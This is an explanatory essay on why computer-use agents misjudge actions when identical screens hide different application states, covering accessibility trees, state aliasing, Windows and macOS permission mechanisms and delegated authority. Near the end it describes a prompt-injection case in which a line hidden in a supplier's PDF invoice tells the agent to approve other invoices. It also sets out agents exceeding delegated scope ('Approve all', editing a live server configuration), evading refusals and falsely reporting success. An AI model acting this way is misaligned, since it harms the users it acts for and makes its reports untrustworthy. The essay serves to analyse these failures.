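# Hidden Application State Behind Identical Screens in Computer-Use Agents

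## How a computer-use agent sees and acts, and what a screen leaves out

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software through its user interface, usually by taking a screenshot, choosing a click or keystroke, and repeating. The screenshot shows only part of what determines an action's result. The account may lack permission for the action a button offers, the login may have expired, or the displayed figures may be out of date, and the screenshot can look the same in each case. Hidden state consists of facts about the software, account or server that affect what an action does but are missing from what the agent currently receives.

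In late 2026 the main developers recommend these agents mostly for office chores. Google's *Computer use*, the documentation for its Gemini models, lists data entry, form filling, testing web applications, and research across websites, such as collecting prices and reviews before a purchase. OpenAI's developer guide lists much the same tasks. OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) suggests working through a screen for dashboards, admin panels and form-heavy work that lack a public API through which another program could do the job directly. Anthropic is more cautious. Its equivalent guide for the Claude models, *Computer use tool*, recommends jobs where speed matters little and warns against work that needs perfect precision unless a person oversees it.

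The best agents are now very good at short desktop tasks but fail most longer ones. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the best agents completed more than 85% of OSWorld-Verified, a standard set of desktop tasks. People completed about 72% in the original OSWorld study. On OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, the best agent completed 20.6%. The paper lists skipped verification and failure to recover hidden state among the documented problems on that benchmark.

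### One cycle of the loop

In a hypothetical task, a finance department has told an agent to approve an invoice for 7,200 euros in a web-based accounting program. The invoice is open in a browser, with an Approve button below the amount.

The model starts with a screenshot. In Google's version, the developer's code sends one with the task, while with Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools, the model can request one as its first action. The model uses the screenshot and the instruction to choose a next step, then outputs a structured request, such as a left click 640 pixels from the left edge and 410 from the top. The model has no direct connection to the computer, so a separate program run by the developer turns the request into a real mouse event, takes a new screenshot and sends it back. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting an action or the cycle reaches a limit set by the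 developer.

A click is a pair of coordinates in an image, and it lands on whatever occupies that point when the mouse event arrives. Anthropic accepts a short text acknowledgment afterwards, such as "OK", which confirms only that the developer's code carried out the click. The code reports an error if the action could not run, for example because the coordinates lay outside the display, but not if the accounting server ignores the click. OpenAI warns that the status "completed" on a requested action means that the model has finished writing the request, and the developer's program still has to perform it.

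The model may plan several actions in one turn, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, in which case it receives no picture between them. OpenAI now recommends short scripts over single clicks for its GPT-6 Astra model, with a new screenshot after each small group of actions. Developers also add pauses. Google's sample code waits up to five seconds for the page to load and then one more second, while Anthropic's example waits half a second. Neither pause guarantees that the server has finished processing the click.

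Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests prompting it to take a screenshot after each step and evaluate the outcome. This is sensible, but the check relies on another screenshot, so it catches only failures that are visible on the screen.

### The accessibility tree and the DOM

Screenshots are the usual observation (everything the agent receives about the computer at one step) because every graphical program displays an image that can be captured. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long workflows across desktop, mobile and web, uses screenshots alone in its main tests because not every application exposes clean data about its controls. But screenshots leave out information about what they show. In an example from *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026), an agent sees the word "Send" but usually cannot tell from the picture whether it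 belongs to an enabled button, or what change on screen would show that pressing it had worked.

Screen readers for blind users face the same difficulty, so browsers and operating systems maintain an accessibility tree, a structured list of the controls in the interface. *Accessibility tree*, a page on the web developer reference site MDN, lists four properties for each entry: a name, a description, a role such as "button" or "link", and a state such as "checked". An agent receives the tree as text. One line might identify a button, its name "Approve" and a reference number, and the model can then request a click on that reference instead of a point on the screen. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* recommends references where the tree is usable, because they still work after a layout shift that would make a click by coordinates miss.

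*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) prints the accessibility-tree entry for an upvote button, which lists the button's name, position, size (15 by 15 pixels) and flags such as enabled, focusable and visible. The entry contains nothing about the user's account, so an agent can't tell from it whether this user's vote would count. One capture of the full tree in the same paper had 2,730 entries, of which 448 belonged to the web page and the rest to the desktop and the browser's own controls.

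The tree is incomplete even as a description of the interface. Anthropic lists canvases (areas where a page paints its own pixels), embedded video, remote desktops and frames from other websites as content that often has no useful entry. Microsoft's *UI Automation Tree Overview* explains that Windows builds parts of the tree only when a program asks for them and offers filtered views, so two programs reading the same window can receive different lists. Developers also often leave out names. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of Android screens for training and testing agents. It found that about 43% of the elements it counted as needing a description had none. For input controls, such as text fields and switches, the figure was 73%, or 69% if the hint text inside a field counts as a name. These shares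 are somewhat too high because the count includes decorative images that need no description, but an unnamed input field is a real obstacle.

On web pages, an agent can use a fuller source, the DOM (document object model), which the browser builds from the page's markup, with objects for its elements, attributes and pieces of text. The browser derives the accessibility tree from the DOM, which is much longer. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of a single field for a weight in kilograms that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines in the tree. The DOM can contain things that the screen does not show, such as hidden form fields, and with luck the account's approval limit might be among them. It leaves out the picture inside an image or a canvas, and everything that the server has not sent to the page.

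Richer observations do help agents. Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex agent a tool that combines the accessibility tree with text recognition and a check after each action, and its success rate on a set of Mac tasks rose from 41.1% to 50.0%. The gain was larger in applications with good accessibility data, from 45.2% to 55.3%. Because the tool changes several things at once, the improvement can't all be attributed to the tree. These gains come from finding and operating controls more reliably. The screenshot, the tree and the DOM all describe the interface on the agent's side, so even a better description of an Approve button doesn't show what the accounting server will do when the agent clicks it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), likewise concludes that relevant state may remain hidden, delayed or stale even when an agent has all three.

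### Where an application keeps its state

An application keeps its state in several places, even though it looks like a single object on the screen. The window holds what the program has drawn, in this case the supplier's name, the amount and the button. The screenshot captures only this drawn content, and only where no other window covers it.

Each window belongs to a process, the running program in the computer's memory. The process keeps track of unsaved edits, the current selection, and which field will receive the next keystroke. The clipboard also holds state, but several programs share it. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) demonstrates its effect with two runs that reach the same blank editor with different text on the clipboard. The same paste command then inserts different text in each run. Files on disk are separate from both the process and the clipboard. Pillai and colleagues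 note that a saved and an unsaved document may differ on the screen by one character in the title bar.

A login session depends on both the browser, which typically sends a token with each request, and the server, which decides whether to keep accepting that token. The browser can display a page long after the server has stopped accepting the token. Resuming the agent does not fix this, as OpenAI warns that continuing the model's conversation does not restore a browser session or a login.

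Finally, the server holds the invoice itself. The window displays a copy from the last time the page fetched its data. The server also keeps the rules on who may approve what, and an approval takes lasting effect only on the server.

Research does not cover these places evenly. Pillai and colleagues divide desktop state into the visible interface, hidden application state, saved files and running processes, plus the context of the task. They have no separate category for logins and servers. Their recordings did not need one, because the web pages were local files that required no network or live accounts. This lets others repeat the test, but it excludes logins and servers, the two places that matter most for the invoice.

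### Four invoices that look the same

Suppose the agent's screen shows the invoice for 7,200 euros with an active Approve button, and that this screen would look the same in any of four situations.

| Case | What is true | Where the fact lives | What a click on Approve does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The account may approve the invoice and the login is live | Server and login session | Approves 7,200 euros |
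| B | The account may approve only up to 5,000 euros | Permission rules on the server | Sends the invoice to a manager |
| C | The login has expired | Login session | Nothing; the click is lost |
| D | A colleague has corrected the amount to 9,200 euros, but the window has not refreshed | Invoice record on the server | Approves 9,200 euros |

In case A the agent should click and report success. In B the click may be harmless, but the agent would be wrong to report that the invoice is approved, because it is still waiting for a manager. In C the agent should log in again and retry. In D the finance department asked for 7,200 euros, so the agent should stop and ask before it approves 2,000 more than that.

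Good software would prevent some of this by making the screens differ. It could grey out the button in B, jump to a login page in C, or push the new amount to the window in D. The example assumes a program that does none of these things and a page whose DOM and accessibility tree match in all four cases. It also assumes that the server approves whatever amount is in its own record, without comparing it to the amount in the window.

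*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual formal description of such a problem, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), for computer-use agents. At step t the software is in a state sₜ, which includes application memory, network state, files and databases. The agent receives only an observation oₜ, with probability Z(oₜ | sₜ, aₜ₋₁). It chooses an action aₜ, and the software moves to a new state with probability T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). A reward function scores the outcome, typically with 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. Because oₜ may not determine sₜ, the agent's policy π(aₜ | hₜ) depends on the history hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ).

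Cases A to D are then four different states that produce the same observation, which is called state aliasing. This also happens outside accounting programs. *ScreenSearch* (Solodko and Wagle, 2026) starts from the same problem in desktop software generally, where nearly identical screens can hide different workflow states.

The agent's history sometimes resolves the ambiguity. If the agent saw a limit of 5,000 euros on the account's profile page before opening the invoice, it has the information to tell B from A. If it went straight to the invoice, it can't tell them apart by reasoning about the screenshot. Keeping the whole history also takes many tokens, the units in which models process their input. Anthropic puts a screenshot at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, so developers of long-running agents may have to shrink or drop old screenshots.

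Training on more screenshots does not remove the problem either. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), which generates artificial training data for such agents, describes an agent that works from screenshots as never receiving the underlying state. Its training data show only how the next screenshot depends on the history and the action, averaged over the hidden states behind the screen. If nearly all the invoices in its training data resembled case A, the agent would learn to expect the click to work, and it would be right on most invoices.

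## What it means for one screen to stand for several states

Every screen leaves out most of the computer's state, and most of what it leaves out is harmless. The accounting server stores thousands of other invoices, and none of them changes what happens when the agent clicks Approve on this one. State aliasing occurs only when the hidden difference changes what at least one action does.

### The definition

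*The GUI Is Not the State* defines the term formally for GUI world models. These models predict the next screen from the current screen and a proposed action, which lets an agent try out an action before taking it. Let h be a history, meaning all the observations and actions up to and including the current screen. Let P(o′ | h, a) be the probability that the next observation is o′ if the agent takes action a after history h. The paper then defines two relations:

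- Histories h and h′ are *observationally equivalent* if they end in the same observation.
- Histories h and h′ are *predictively equivalent* if P(o′ | h, a) = P(o′ | h′, a) for every next observation o′ and every action a under consideration.

State aliasing means that two histories lead to the same screen, but at least one action from that screen would have a different result depending on the history. For example, scrolling down an invoice may look the same whether or not the account has a 5,000-euro limit, but clicking Approve leads to different screens.

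This definition is narrow, partly because it compares only the next screen. Suppose the accounting program shows the same "Thank you" page after every click on Approve. Cases A and D then look the same before and after the click, although the server has approved 7,200 euros in one and 9,200 in the other. The definition still covers this pair if reloading the invoice is one of the actions, because a reload shows the new amount in case D. It doesn't cover differences that the program never displays.

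The definition also compares histories, although the difference that matters is often in the application's state. An agent that went straight to the invoice has seen and done exactly the same things in case A as in case B. By this definition, the two cases share one history and one set of probabilities, so nothing is aliased and the click merely has an uncertain result. The paper's own test cases avoid this problem because the agent's earlier steps differ within each pair. For example, the agent copies different text to the clipboard. An approval limit that an administrator set last year creates no such difference in the agent's steps. Yet Chen and colleagues count permission status as part of the state that an agent may need to reason about, along with logs, tool outputs and files.

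Comparing states makes more sense for an agent at work. Two states are aliased if they give the same observation but at least one action has different results in them, whether those results appear on the next screen or only on the server. All four invoices meet this broader definition. However, researchers must know the hidden state to apply it, and they often can't when the application runs on somebody else's server.

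### Robots and cockpits

Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, called this idea perceptual aliasing. Their program learned to pick green blocks out of a pile. It viewed the pile through two movable markers, each reporting on one object at a time, so it received only 20 bits of information. Two different piles could produce the same 20 bits if the markers rested on similar-looking parts.

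Their simplest example shows that aliasing can do damage even when the best action is the same in both states. An agent moves along a row of eight positions, with a reward of 5,000 at the right-hand end. Each extra step before the reward multiplies its value by 0.8, so moving right is worth 2,048 from the third position and 4,000 from the sixth. If those two positions look identical, moving right is still correct in both, but the agent learns an average of their values, which makes the third position seem better than it is. From the fourth position, stepping back then looks better than stepping forward. Once the agent starts going back, it rarely reaches the sixth position, so the average falls, the agent goes forward again, and the policy never settles.

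Whitehead and Ballard wanted to keep some aliasing, which they said could be "a blessing or a curse". A representation that merges situations calling for the same treatment makes learning much easier. To deal with harmful aliasing, where the merged situations call for different actions, they let the program look around by moving a marker four times before each real action. This works only if at least one view distinguishes the situations, which they assumed. The assumption is reasonable for a pile of blocks but doubtful for an accounting program, which may not display the approval limit on any page.

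Lonnie Chrisman addressed the problem in 1992 with a learner that builds up a memory. The method splits the states of the learner's internal model, according to *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* (1994). *The GUI Is Not the State* cites both works and presents its definition as an application of known ideas to graphical interfaces.

People make the same kind of mistake. Researchers who study human-machine interaction call it a mode error when an operator does something that would be right in one mode of the machine while it is in another. Mode errors can be as minor as typing a password with caps lock on or as serious as flying with the autopilot in the wrong mode. In 2002 Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann turned the problem into a formal test of the display. The analyst sorts the machine's states into classes that the user must treat differently, then runs a model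 of the machine alongside a model of what the user can infer from the display and earlier actions. The display fails if the user can ever place the machine in one class while it is in another.

The invoice screen fails this test because the user should stop in case D and go ahead in case A. Unlike predictive equivalence, the test ignores hidden differences that do not change what the user should do, which is usually what a designer wants. It also attributes the fault to the screen, and changing the screen is often the best repair. However, developers of computer-use agents usually cannot redesign the software their agents use.

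### How much a hidden difference costs

Suppose that among invoices that look identical on screen, 80% are case A and 20% are case B, and that the next page always reads "Approved" in case A and "Sent to manager" in case B. A predictor that sees only the screen must give the same forecast for both.

The usual penalty for a forecast is the log loss, which is log₂(1/p) bits if the forecast gave probability p to what actually happened. Certainty in the right result costs nothing, and a probability of one half costs 1 bit. The best single forecast here matches the frequencies, with 80% for "Approved" and 20% for "Sent to manager". Its average loss is

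0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 0.258 + 0.464 ≈ 0.72 bits.

Every other forecast has a higher average loss. A 50/50 forecast has an average loss of 1 bit. Giving "Approved" a 99% probability raises the average loss to 1.34 bits, because that forecast is badly wrong on one invoice in five. A predictor with access to the actual case would have zero loss.

*The GUI Is Not the State* gives the general formula. If case A has probability π_A and case B has π_B, the smallest possible extra loss is the minimum over q of

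π_A · D(P_A ‖ q) + π_B · D(P_B ‖ q).

Here P_A and P_B are the true probabilities of the results in each case, q is the shared forecast, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra loss from forecasting q when the truth is P. The minimum is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between P_A and P_B, which is above zero whenever they differ and shrinks as the results overlap more. If half of the case B invoices also led to a page reading "Approved", the unavoidable extra loss would fall from 0.72 to 0.27 bits.

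A simpler limit applies to an agent that must pick one of two incompatible actions. Suppose the agent should click Approve if an invoice is within the account's limit and email a manager instead if it isn't. If 80% of invoices are within the limit but the screen doesn't show which, an agent that always clicks is right 80% of the time. Mixing the two actions at random lowers accuracy. An agent that clicks on a random 80% of invoices and emails on the other 20% is right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

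| Share of invoices in case B | Smallest average loss for a predictor | Best accuracy for an agent that must choose |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 50% |
| 20% | 0.72 bits | 80% |
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 95% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 99% |

The bottom row is the worrying one in practice. An agent that is right 99% of the time looks excellent in a test, but the table doesn't show how much harm its mistakes do in the remaining 1%.

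*HalluClear* (Jin, Yang et al., 2026) states the limit on actions more generally. It compares the best policy that uses only the agent's information with an ideal policy that also has privileged information, such as the DOM or a replay of what happened later. The restricted policy can never do better on average, and it does strictly worse under perceptual aliasing, which the paper defines as states that produce the same observation but have different *best actions*. If the department were happy for the agent to click in both case A and case B, the two would not count as aliased under this definition, although a world model would still be unable to predict the next page.

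### Would better vision help?

Vision models keep improving, so it is natural to expect the problem to go away. The argument that it won't has three premises:

1. The screen is a rendering of the computer's state, and some different states produce the same picture.
2. The agent chooses its action from the picture alone.
3. For at least one such pair of states, no single action is right in both.

If all three hold, the agent behaves the same way in both states and is wrong in at least one of them. An agent that chooses at random has the same chance of taking each action in both. A better vision model extracts more from the picture, but the picture is the same in both states.

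*The GUI Is Not the State* splits a world model's avoidable loss into two parts. The first is the information that the history contains but the model's input lacks. The second is the model's failure to use its input well. Better vision reduces only the second part. In the invoice example, if the agent saw the approval limit on an earlier page but the world model receives only the current screen, the first part is 0.72 bits, however good the model is.

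The logic is sound, but each premise is open to attack.

Remembering earlier steps can resolve which state a screen stands for, and computer-use agents, unlike most GUI world models, normally receive some of their own history. But the agent may never have seen the fact that distinguishes the states, may no longer have the screenshot that showed it, or may remember a fact that has since changed.

Deciding how much history to keep is also an old problem. *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* points out that a fixed memory window is a poor compromise, since different steps of a task need different amounts of history. If the window is too short, the agent still confuses hidden states with one another, and if it is too long, the number of situations for which the agent must learn a response grows exponentially. That growth was a bigger problem for the learners of the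 1990s than it is for a language model, which does not store a separate response for every history. But having the history does not ensure that a model uses it. The world models in *The GUI Is Not the State* failed most of the paper's paired tests even when they received the full history.

**Truly identical screens may be rare.** Real screens contain clocks, notification badges and account names, and one of these may reveal the hidden state. In the paired tests, researchers had to work hard to get exact matches. They steered two runs of an Android app back to the same screen, cropped the images, removed timestamps from the actions and compared digital fingerprints of everything the model would receive. All 800 pairs matched, but because the researchers built them on purpose, they are weak evidence of how often such matches occur in ordinary work.

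I think this objection is weaker than it first appears.

Two pictures can differ without revealing the hidden state. The clock may read 10:02 in case A and 10:05 in case D, but the time doesn't show that a colleague has changed the amount. The first premise can therefore be relaxed to allow differences that carry no information about the hidden state. If there is an informative cue, even a faint one, better vision helps.

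Developers can also create aliasing by accident. Cropping or shrinking a screenshot may remove the only cue that distinguishes two states. The desktop exploration system built by Solodko and Wagle recognizes near-duplicate screens and pools what it has learned about the same action across them. This saves a lot of repeated exploration, but pooling hides small differences between screens even when they matter.

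**Some actions are safe in every state.** The 80% limit applies to an agent that must choose between clicking and emailing now. Usually it can do something else first, such as reloading the invoice, opening the account's profile page or asking the user. Even if only one invoice in 100 were in case D, an agent that skipped the reload would approve, per invoice, an average of 20 euros that the finance department had not asked for, so reloading is clearly worth the few seconds it takes.

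This objection refutes the third premise in many everyday cases, but a safe action is not always available. Reloading a half-completed form may erase it, and asking a person about every invoice defeats the purpose of having an agent. The safe action must also reveal the relevant fact, or at least avoid the harm. Reloading the invoice shows a changed amount but may not show an approval limit.

The argument is therefore strongest when the agent has never seen the hidden fact, has no cue to it on the screen and cannot easily check it. These conditions apply more to permissions and other people's edits than to the clipboard, whose contents usually come from the agent's own earlier steps.

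### Failures that resemble aliasing

An agent clicks Approve and the page does not change. Liu and colleagues list several possible causes of a failed step, including an old observation, an ambiguous target, an error in converting coordinates, keyboard focus in the wrong place and an application that did not respond. These causes have different remedies but may all produce the same log of clicks and screenshots.

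Hidden state is probably most often confused with misreading the screen. Jin and colleagues judge an agent against the best decision available from the same information, so they don't blame it for what it could not have known. Nobody can compute that best decision, so they use human experts who see only what the agent sees. If an expert would have noticed a cue that the agent missed, the agent misread the screen. The errors they catalogue include inventing an element that isn't there and mistaking what a control does. The standard is imprecise in borderline cases, because software can detect a difference of a few pixels that no expert would notice.

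Whether two states are aliased depends on what the agent receives as well as on the software. For example, many programs put a mark in the title bar of an unsaved file. If the mark is legible in the screenshot and the agent closes the file anyway, the agent has misread or ignored it. If the developer's program crops the title bar out of the screenshot, the saved and unsaved files are aliased for that agent, although a person at the same computer could tell them apart.

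Keyboard focus is similar. Pillai and colleagues class it as hidden application state, and they give a blinking cursor as an example of a visible change that doesn't matter to the task. But the cursor often shows which field has the focus. If a screenshot is taken while the cursor is invisible, it may not show which of two text fields is focused, though the accessibility tree still marks the focused one. The agent can also avoid the problem by clicking the right field before typing.

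A greyed-out button shows that a click will do nothing, so an agent that clicks it repeatedly is misreading the screen. The reason the button is disabled may still be hidden, though. A required field may be empty, or the account may lack permission. Clicking does nothing in either state, but filling in the field enables the button only in the first, so the two states are aliased with respect to filling in the field.

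Failures can also be random. Suppose the server drops one request in 20, regardless of the account or invoice. The same click in the same state will then sometimes fail. Even a predictor given the complete state would have an average loss of 0.29 bits. None of this loss comes from aliasing, because the probability of failure is the same in every state. Retrying may help with a dropped request, but not when the account lacks permission.

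The line between hidden state and randomness depends on how much counts as state. If the server drops requests only when its queue is full, the failures look random to the agent, but the length of the queue would predict them. The practical test for randomness is to restore the same starting state and repeat the action. *The GUI Is Not the State* did this for one pair from each of its 25 templates, running both sides three times. All 150 runs gave the expected result. If each run had had a 2% chance of going wrong, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been about 95%, so randomness is not a plausible explanation for the differences within those pairs. Developers can rarely run this test on a live server because they cannot restore its exact state.

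Unclear instructions leave an agent uncertain about what the user wants, rather than about the state of the software. If the user writes "approve the Meyer invoice" and the screen lists two, the agent may know what each click would do but not which invoice the user meant. Reloading the screen won't resolve this, but asking the user will. Pillai and colleagues instead include the task's context, with any corrections and safety constraints, in their definition of desktop state. That is convenient for describing everything an agent needs to know, but it mixes facts the agent can look up in the software with facts only the user can supply.

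Finally, a stale observation was accurate when the agent took it but went out of date before the agent acted. Case D can be aliasing or staleness, depending on when the colleague changed the amount. If the change came before the screenshot, the screenshot accurately captures a window that still shows the old amount, which is aliasing. If the change came between the screenshot and the click, the observation is stale, which can happen even in a program that updates its window instantly.

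## The same button under different permissions

In case B, the account's 5,000-euro limit sends the invoice to a manager. That limit is part of the account's permission scope, the set of operations and data that the account may use. A click can depend on three kinds of permission:

- the user's role in the application, which the accounting server checks
- the operating system's rules on what the agent's program may see and control
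- the authority that the user has delegated to the agent

A click can satisfy one kind of permission and fail another. A finance director's account may be able to approve any invoice, but Windows may block the agent's click, or the director may only have asked for a list of unpaid invoices. Chen and colleagues make the same general point, that the action a model selects is not the same as the permission the system exercises.

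Most of the evidence on this comes from vendors' documentation, which shows how the mechanisms work but not how often agents run into them.

### The role inside the application

A click on Approve in a typical web application sets off the following steps:

1. The browser sends the server the invoice number, the requested operation and the login token.
2. The server identifies the account and looks up its role, such as clerk or approver.
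3. The server compares the role with the details of the invoice, such as its amount and department.
4. The server approves the invoice, refuses, or passes it to someone else.
5. The page displays whatever message its programmers chose for that result.

The agent chooses its click before step 1, and afterwards it sees only the message from step 5.

A page may show an active button to an account that can't use it for several reasons. The programmers may have designed one page for all roles and left the permission check to the server. An administrator may have changed the account's role after the page loaded. The rule may also depend on the invoice. For example, many companies don't let employees approve invoices they entered themselves, so the same account can approve one invoice and not the next.

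Roles also filter what the page shows. If a user asks whether any invoices are overdue and the agent finds an empty list, there may be no overdue invoices, or the account may have access only to its own department's invoices. The agent will probably answer "none" either way. When that answer is wrong, the mistake is hard to catch because no click failed and no error appeared. Totals, search results and "select all" can also omit records the account can't access.

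### Clicks that Windows blocks

Windows gives each process an integrity level, which Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* describes as a measurement of trust. A disk-partitioning tool has a high level and a web browser has a low one. When an administrator signs in, Windows creates two access tokens, a standard one and a full one. Programs the administrator starts normally run with the standard token, which doesn't carry administrator rights. A program gets the full token only through a step called elevation, which usually requires the user's consent.

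User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) restricts simulated input by integrity level, mainly to stop malware from operating an administrator's tools. It also affects computer-use agents, because they work by simulating input. According to Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)*, a program can use SendInput, the standard Windows function for simulating input, only on programs with an equal or lower integrity level.

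Suppose a user has opened a disk-partitioning tool as an administrator and asks an agent to finish the job, but the agent's program is running with ordinary rights. The screenshot shows the tool's Continue button as usual, because UIPI restricts input but not screen capture. The model requests a click and the agent's program calls SendInput, but Windows blocks the click and the next screenshot is unchanged. If the user had also started the agent's program as an administrator, the click would have partitioned the disk.

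SendInput returns the number of events it inserted into the input stream, and GetLastError gives details of errors, but Microsoft warns that neither will show that UIPI caused a failure. The agent's program therefore can't distinguish a blocked click from other failures using these values. The model gets even less information, only an unchanged screen, so it may well click again, which won't help.

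Running the agent's program as an administrator removes the obstacle, but any mistaken click could then reach the disk tool.

### The prompt that the agent cannot see

When an agent opens a Windows installer that needs administrator rights, User Account Control (UAC) handles the elevation. The result depends on the account and on settings that the installer's icon doesn't show.

| Account and setting | What happens when the agent opens the installer |
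|---|---|
| Administrator, default prompt | Windows asks for consent on the secure desktop |
| Administrator, "Never notify" | Windows approves the request without a prompt |
| Standard user, default prompt | Windows asks for an administrator's credentials on the secure desktop |
| Standard user, "Automatically deny elevation requests" | Windows displays an "Access denied" error |

The "Never notify" setting affects the outcome of elevation requests as well as how often messages appear. Microsoft's *UAC Architecture* explains that under this setting, Windows approves every request from an administrator and denies every request from a standard user. The "Access denied" error in the last row comes from a separate policy. Microsoft's *User Account Control* page on standard users says most organizations with standard-user desktops choose that policy to reduce help desk calls.

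The secure desktop is a separate screen on which only trusted system processes can run. When a program requests elevation, Windows dims the user's desktop, switches to the secure one and waits for a Yes or No. A person sees the prompt, but the agent's program is still on the ordinary desktop, so it can't capture or click the prompt. Depending on how it takes screenshots, it may get an error or a black image. If it took its last screenshot just before the switch, the model gets an image in which the installer seems to have done nothing.

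This separation is deliberate. Microsoft's *User Account Control* page on the secure desktop describes attacks that imitate the prompt to steal a password, or draw a false mouse cursor so that the user unknowingly clicks Allow. The separation also prevents an agent from approving its own request for administrator rights, which is useful even when there is no attacker.

Administrators can turn off the secure desktop, which makes elevation prompts appear on the ordinary desktop. Microsoft's *User Account Control* page on accessibility programs describes another policy that lets these programs move the prompts there, for instance during remote assistance. An agent may therefore see the prompt on one computer but not on another. Seeing the prompt doesn't give the agent's program permission to answer it.

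Windows can also make a forbidden change appear to work. When some old programs try to save settings in a protected folder such as Program Files, Windows saves the change to a private copy in the user's profile instead. It checks that copy first when the same user's program later reads the settings, so an agent that reopens the program to check its change will find it in place. Other users of the computer will still see the old setting, and so will anyone who runs the program as an administrator. Microsoft calls this redirection a short-term fix and limits it to 32-bit programs that don't declare which rights they need. A 64-bit program gets an "access denied" message instead, which is much better for an agent because the change doesn't falsely appear to work.

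A newer feature would make elevated programs differ more from ordinary ones. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* describes running elevated programs under a hidden, separate account that has its own settings and may lack access to the user's network drives. The same program could then open with different preferences and missing files when elevated. Microsoft listed the feature in an October 2025 update but withdrew it and plans to roll it out later.

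### Seeing and clicking on a Mac

An agent on macOS needs two permissions. Screen recording lets it capture the windows of other programs, and accessibility lets it read and operate their controls. The user grants each separately in the Privacy & Security settings, so an agent can have one without the other.

Without the screen-recording permission, some older capture functions return a normal-looking picture of the desktop with the other programs' windows missing, so an agent could reasonably conclude that nothing is open. Newer capture functions report an error that points to the cause. If the agent has screen-recording permission but not accessibility permission, it receives accurate screenshots, but its clicks have no effect. The usual function for posting a simulated click returns nothing that would reveal the failure.

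Apple gives developers separate functions that report whether a program has each permission, so an agent's program can check before it starts. This check matters because macOS grants each permission to a particular program. If a developer runs an agent's script from a terminal window, macOS generally applies the terminal's permissions, and the same script may stop working when something else launches it. Permissions can also lapse. Since macOS 15, released in 2024, the system has periodically asked users to reconfirm screen recording for some programs, and if a user declines, the agent can no longer see the screen.

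### What the user has delegated

The third kind of permission is often the weakest, because there may be no software enforcing it. Suppose the finance director asks the agent to approve one invoice, from the supplier Meyer, on a page that also has an "Approve all" button. If the agent clicks that button, Windows delivers the click. According to a Microsoft developer blog, synthetic input goes through the input system like input from hardware, so the browser handles the click as it would the director's. The server approves all the invoices because the login is valid and the role has sufficient authority, and neither Windows, the browser nor the server checks the click against the director's request.

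Here the agent knew its instructions and exceeded them, which is an error, not hidden state. Delegated authority becomes hidden state when a setting or policy outside the agent's view enforces it. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, an October 2026 post on Microsoft's Windows blog, gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent may change the website's files, but it may only read the live server's configuration. If it opens the configuration in an editor, the text looks the same whether or not the policy allows changes, and the difference appears only when the agent tries to save.

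### Four ways for a click to end

The same click can end in four ways, and each invites a different mistake.

| Outcome | Example | What the agent sees | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible refusal | "Access denied" when it opens an installer | An error message | Looking for a way around the rule |
| Silent refusal | UIPI blocks the click | The same screen as before | Clicking again, or reporting success |
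| Different workflow | Case B sends the invoice to a manager | Often a confirmation | Reporting that the invoice is approved |
| Success beyond what the user meant to allow | "Approve all" approves every invoice | A normal confirmation | Carrying on |

If the application refuses a click, the data stay unchanged, and a visible refusal also shows that something went wrong. In case B, a manager still looks at the invoice and may catch a mistake. If a click succeeds but does more than the user meant to allow, the data change and everything on the screen looks right, so another screenshot would only confirm that the click worked.

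This outcome is the hardest to notice, and some of its effects, such as a completed bank transfer, are hard to reverse. It isn't always the worst, though. Approving a legitimate invoice a day early does little harm, while a silent refusal could leave an urgent payment unsent.

### The confused deputy

Computer scientists studied a version of this problem long before AI agents existed. Norm Hardy named it the confused deputy in a 1988 article about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The company's compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable code, had permission to write in a system directory because it recorded usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to write debugging output, and when one of them named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to write to that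 file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

A computer-use agent can be in the compiler's position. It acts with the user's permissions, but it also reads text written by people who don't have them. Suppose a supplier adds a line to a PDF invoice telling the reader to approve two older invoices. The supplier can't approve anything in the accounting program, but if the agent follows the instruction, the server checks the director's role, which permits the approvals, and accepts them. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) calls this attack cross-prompt injection, in which malicious content in a document or interface overrides the agent's instructions.

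The coding agent's case is slightly different because nobody deceives it. It may decide that changing the server's configuration is the fastest way to finish, and break the live site by doing so. *Microsoft Execution Containers* points out that a step which makes sense for the agent's task may go further than the developer intended to allow. In both cases the agent has more authority than the task needs, and the system checks only whether it *can* act, not on whose behalf or for what purpose.

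Hardy's remedy was to tie the permission to the request. The user would give the compiler the right to write to one particular file, and the compiler would use only that right to write the debugging output. The equivalent for the director would be permission to approve the Meyer invoice once. Ordinary business software rarely offers permissions this narrow, so an agent that uses the director's browser session gets all the permissions of the director's role.

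### The user's account or a separate one

The simplest way to run an agent is under the user's own account. The agent can then open the user's files and programs and use any website where the user is logged in. The account's limits still apply, but they fit a person whom the employer trusts with much more than this task. The agent can see most of the user's data, but the setup doesn't show it which permitted actions the user meant to delegate, because they all work. The records are also less useful because they list the agent's actions under the user's name.

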